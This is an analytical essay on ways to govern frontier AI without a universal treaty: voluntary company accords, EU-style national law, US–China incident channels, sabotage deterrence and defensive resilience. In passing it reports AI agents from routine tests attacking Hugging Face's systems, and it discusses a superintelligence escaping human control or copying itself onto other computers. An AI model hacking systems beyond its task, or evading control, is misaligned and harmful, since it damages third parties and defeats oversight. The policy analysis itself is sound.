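Many AI problems don't need common rules. *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis, Clare and colleagues, 2024) assesses nine policy areas by four factors that give states a reason to govern together: cross-border externalities (effects on people in other countries), regulatory arbitrage, uneven capacity to regulate, and interoperability (the ability of different countries' rules and systems to work together). It finds that international governance would have strong benefits in five areas: oversight of companies that provide compute, content provenance (records of where an image or text came from), model evaluations, incident monitoring and risk management. The benefits are lower or mixed for data privacy, the provenance of training data, chip distribution and bias. A summary published under the same title by the Centre for Future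 Generations, one of the partner organisations, suggests that countries could govern those four areas nationally or with less cooperation.

The rating for chip distribution may seem odd, but the few exporting countries can withhold chips without a universal rule.

The four factors have different remedies, so a strong case for international governance is not enough to justify a treaty. Interoperability mostly needs technical standards. If one country classifies a system as low-risk and another as high-risk, the developer may have to pay for two assessments. *Position* (2026) proposes a shared, machine-readable way to describe AI risks, which would supplement national laws. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) predicts that coordination will come from networks with no central authority, as it does in food safety and finance.

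Governments that lack the capacity to regulate AI need money and trained staff. Keeping developers from moving to places with weaker rules requires a common minimum standard, but only among the places where they could realistically go, and few places can host a frontier training run. Harm that crosses borders is the hardest problem, because the government that could prevent it may bear little of it. A binding duty makes the most sense for this problem, so the alternatives to a universal treaty matter most for dangerous work whose victims live in other countries.

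### Promises by companies

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed what Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as a voluntary accord on controls, audits and board oversight. The executives came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* sets out four layers of control:

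1. The company monitors its models during training and deployment, and keeps them from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The first layer covers training as well as products, so it addresses the kind of internal work that led to the breaches of 2026. But the accord has no effect on companies that stay out, and companies can evidently choose the commitments that suit them. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, and no Chinese developer signed. In November, Microsoft signed the Paris Declaration, but Google and Meta did not.

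Outsiders will also find the accord hard to check. It names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. The auditors report to the company's own board, so the public may never learn what they found.

The US government has its own voluntary scheme that lets officials examine the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release, Newsday (2026) reported in June. In September, a coalition including the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) asked Trump to publish the framework for these reviews, which was still confidential (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Foreign governments can hardly rely on these reviews without seeing the rules.

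Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it as a treaty or a statute. American consumer law may give it a little force, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive customers and has done so over broken privacy promises. A company that advertised independent audits but never had them done would risk legal action, though one whose audits were weak probably would not.

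Voluntary promises are hardest to keep under competition. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. In February 2026 it removed that pledge, and under the new policy it would not pause unless it had a significant lead. The change is understandable, since a lone pause might let a less careful company take the lead. But it means the commitment to pause would not apply in a close race, when developers are least cautious in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model. Anthropic could also change its policy without anyone's consent, whereas a state usually has to give notice before it leaves a treaty.

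Promises last longer when they demand little. An audit is a small burden for a leading developer, and it is less of a competitive disadvantage if rivals have agreed to one too. The accord could therefore improve routine safety almost at once, but it is a poor substitute for a rule that requires a large sacrifice.

### National laws with effects abroad

The EU's AI Act already imposes rules on foreign developers without a treaty. The European Commission can investigate, which makes compliance easier to check than it would be under a voluntary accord.

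The worst thing the EU can do to a company with no European staff or assets is to shut it out of the European market. If that market brings a developer $5 billion in profit each year, the developer will accept tests that cost $100 million, but it would rather leave Europe than accept a pause that it expects to cost $20 billion. The threat of losing market access is therefore enough to enforce testing and reporting, but not a long halt to frontier training.

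They also miss military projects and models that a company uses only internally, like the main one in the Hugging Face attack. Open-weight models are another gap because, as *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* explains, regulators cannot easily attribute harm from them to the original provider. The paper recommends that Britain offer open-weight developers free evaluations and safety certificates to bring them into its system. Participation would be voluntary, so reckless developers could stay out even if careful ones joined. The proposed British law is also some way off, since the government's AI update in September 2026 listed no frontier AI bill.

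Foreign governments may retaliate. In August 2025, Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he said discriminated against American technology companies. The EU can withstand this pressure better than Australia could, but even the EU has to weigh stricter AI rules against possible tariffs on its exports.

American law would do far more than European law to control today's most advanced AI, because it applies to the leading companies' laboratories as well as their products. Congress could already pass a law requiring tests before internal use. Democrats won both chambers on 3 November, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, and VOA reports that one Democrat, Representative Yassamin Ansari, has called for a pause in advanced development and a ban on superintelligence. Trump could veto any such bill, and American law would still not cover Chinese laboratories.

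### Talks between Washington and Beijing

On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials that the two governments alert each other to serious AI incidents. The talks excluded export controls on chips, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Later that week, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026).

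The fact sheet left it unclear which incidents would be serious enough, or what each side would tell the other, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The channel was still not working in mid-November, and the two governments relied mostly on direct contact between senior officials, according to sources in a Reuters report carried by VOA.

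That delay proves little so far. The United States and the Soviet Union took ten weeks to open their hotline after agreeing on it in June 1963, and the AI channel was less than eight weeks old. But the hotline only had to connect two teletype machines, and an alert system for AI needs agreement on what counts as an incident.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said both countries should do more to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). China's written account included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. A day after the meeting, CNA noted that the White House had yet to publish its own account.

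Bessent announced the most specific result on television, saying the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved (quoted in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement from the talks included this agreement, according to VOA. It is also unclear what "involved" means, since an officer who approves 500 machine-selected targets in an hour is involved in every decision but has about seven seconds for each. The agreement concerns how armed forces use AI, so it would not affect how a laboratory trains or tests a model.

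Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reported that Trump told Fox News both he and Xi wanted regulations. At the APEC summit in Shenzhen that same week, Trump vowed to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate AI, according to WFTV's *APEC serves as a backdrop as big power politics eclipse talk* (2026). The two statements are compatible if he prefers national rules or a private arrangement with China, but neither commits him to anything.

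An understanding between the US and China could cover most frontier development by consent, which no other alternative does. Their agreements so far don't limit any of it. A government can also only send an alert about what it knows. OpenAI's own security alert came eight days after its agents began to attack Hugging Face, and until then the company could not have told the US government anything to pass on. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* lists the absence of private companies among the alert channel's weaknesses.

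The same article reports that on 8 September, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of campaigns to copy American models through distillation (training one model on another's output). China called the accusation groundless. The talks have survived that dispute and the new chip controls, but a channel can fail in a crisis. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

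A working channel would still be valuable. If an American company's AI agents accidentally broke into Chinese hospitals' computer systems, China might mistake it for a deliberate attack, and a prompt, credible warning could prevent retaliation.

### Threats of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes a form of deterrence that needs no treaty, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The paper is by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer. They argue that if a state tried to gain dominance through superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project. The rivals might begin with spying and covert interference, then attack the data centre's computers or power supply, and finally bomb the data centre. Knowing this, no state would try. Hendrycks and his co-authors think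 the leading powers are already in roughly this position, because data centres are easy to damage.

Unlike the other alternatives, sabotage can affect a great power that has agreed to nothing. But it has to work very reliably. Let G be what a state expects to gain if its project succeeds, L what it loses if rivals sabotage the project, and s the chance that they do so in time. The threat deters the state only if:

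s > G / (G + L)

If the gain and the loss are equal, a chance of being stopped above one half is enough to deter a state. If lasting dominance is worth 20 times as much as the lost data centre, the chance must exceed 95 per cent. The more decisive superintelligence would be, therefore, the more reason rivals have to stop it, but the harder it is to deter a state from trying to build it. States could increase the loss by threatening wider punishment, but that would also bring them closer to war.

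A state expects to gain less from building a superintelligence if it doubts that it could control the system. According to VOA, Wang wrote on 22 November 2026 that it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a superintelligence vastly more capable than people. A government that shared this view would be easier to deter.

Deterring AI projects by threatening sabotage is less like nuclear deterrence than the name suggests. A state retaliates after a nuclear attack, which is unmistakable, but it would have to sabotage a rival's AI project before the project succeeded, relying on intelligence about work inside a building. David Abecassis, who later helped write the US–China draft treaty, argued in a 2025 response that states would have to draw their red lines early, because they might have too little time to react once AI was improving itself. Earlier red lines would give states more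 time to react, but more harmless projects would cross them.

This kind of deterrence also doesn't address accidents. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from routine tests, not from a bid for world dominance, so no threat of sabotage would have prevented the tests. Besides deterrence, Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to keep chips and dangerous models away from terrorists and other rogue actors.

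### Better defences

Resilience means reducing the damage from dangerous AI wherever it comes from. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposes "d/acc", which stands mainly for "defensive acceleration". He wants developers to speed up technologies that favour defenders over attackers, such as secure software, air filters, early detection of outbreaks and faster vaccines.

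Defensive measures don't require cooperation from countries that refuse to join a treaty. A country can test its own defences, and it benefits from them even if its rivals do nothing. Competition between companies may help, since they earn money by selling security.

Some cyber defences can work within weeks. In June 2026, Trump signed an order that encourages developers to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release. Operators could use that time to find and fix flaws before attackers have the same model. Earlier drafts proposed 90 days of early access, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The order also commits the government to work with companies to "harden" their information systems, as quoted in EY's *Trump administration executive action alert*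 (2026).

A software fix protects only those who install it. The WannaCry malware disrupted British hospitals in May 2017, two months after Microsoft published a fix. Poorer countries and small organisations are likely to fall furthest behind, and early access to new models would widen the gap if it went mainly to American operators. Resilience therefore also depends on the uneven capacity that Dennis and colleagues identify, though the remedy is to provide help rather than impose obligations.

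Biological defence takes longer. An epidemic shrinks once each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. If each infects three at first, defences must cut transmission by more than two thirds. Suppose cleaner indoor air cuts it by 40 per cent and early detection cuts the remainder by another 40 per cent. Each case then leads to 1.08 more (3 × 0.6 × 0.6), so the epidemic still grows, though slowly. A third measure that cut the remaining transmission by 10 per cent would lower the number to 0.97. Several imperfect defences can succeed together, but engineers would need years to improve the ventilation of most buildings.

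Vaccines would come later in the outbreak. The first Covid-19 vaccine was authorised 326 days after the virus's genetic sequence was published, and the G7 governments have since backed a target of 100 days for future pandemics. Even 100 days would be slow if cases doubled every week, because they would multiply about 20,000-fold in that time.

Resilience offers the least protection against a lasting loss of control of AI. Better security would make it harder for an AI system to copy itself onto other computers, but a system far more capable than its defenders might keep finding new ways in.

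### What could grow into a treaty

| Measure | Effect on holdouts | Can outsiders check it? | Does it survive competition? | How soon? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company promises | None on companies that don't sign | Hardly, unless auditors publish | If the promise is cheap | Now |
| National law with effects abroad | Strong on companies that need the market, weak on internal and military work | Yes, for products | If the market is worth more than the rule costs | Now in the EU |
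| US–China understanding | Could cover most frontier work, but limits none yet | Not yet | Uncertain | Months for alerts, longer for limits |
| Threat of sabotage | Can affect any state | Only through intelligence | It depends on rivalry and may worsen it | Partly now |
| Resilience | Reduces the harm they cause | Yes, each country can test its own | Yes | Weeks for software, years for biology |

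Combining these measures would remove many of their separate weaknesses. They could deal fairly well with commercial products, routine testing and moderate cyberattacks. Secret work by a leading power would remain largely unchecked, since only the threat of sabotage affects it directly.

Three of the measures could lead to a treaty. The White House accord says that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and governments could later agree to require the same audits of one another's companies. A national law has led to a treaty before. In 1977 the United States banned its companies from bribing foreign officials. The companies complained that foreign rivals could still pay bribes, so the US government pressed other countries to adopt similar bans, and in 1997 the members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, signed a convention against such bribery.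 An American law on internal testing might create similar pressure for a common rule, though the bribery convention took 20 years.

An agreement between two powers can spread quickly to other states. In August 1967, the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and other states began signing the final version in July 1968. For AI, the United States and China would first have to agree on limits, which they would not need to do to set up a channel for communicating about incidents.

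Deterrence comes closer to replacing a treaty, because it is meant to work without consent. But Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest inspections to make each side's work more visible, and those inspections would need much of the same technology as a treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union were already deterring each other when they signed a treaty in 1972 to limit missile defences.

Resilience could replace a treaty for dangers that defenders can contain. But Buterin himself suggested in a follow-up essay in January 2025 that if legal liability for AI harms proved too weak, governments might prepare to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical moment. Under his proposal, industrial AI chips would stop working unless several international bodies approved their continued use each week. This would work only if nearly all such chips contained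 the mechanism, so the main producing countries would have to agree on it years before anyone needed it.
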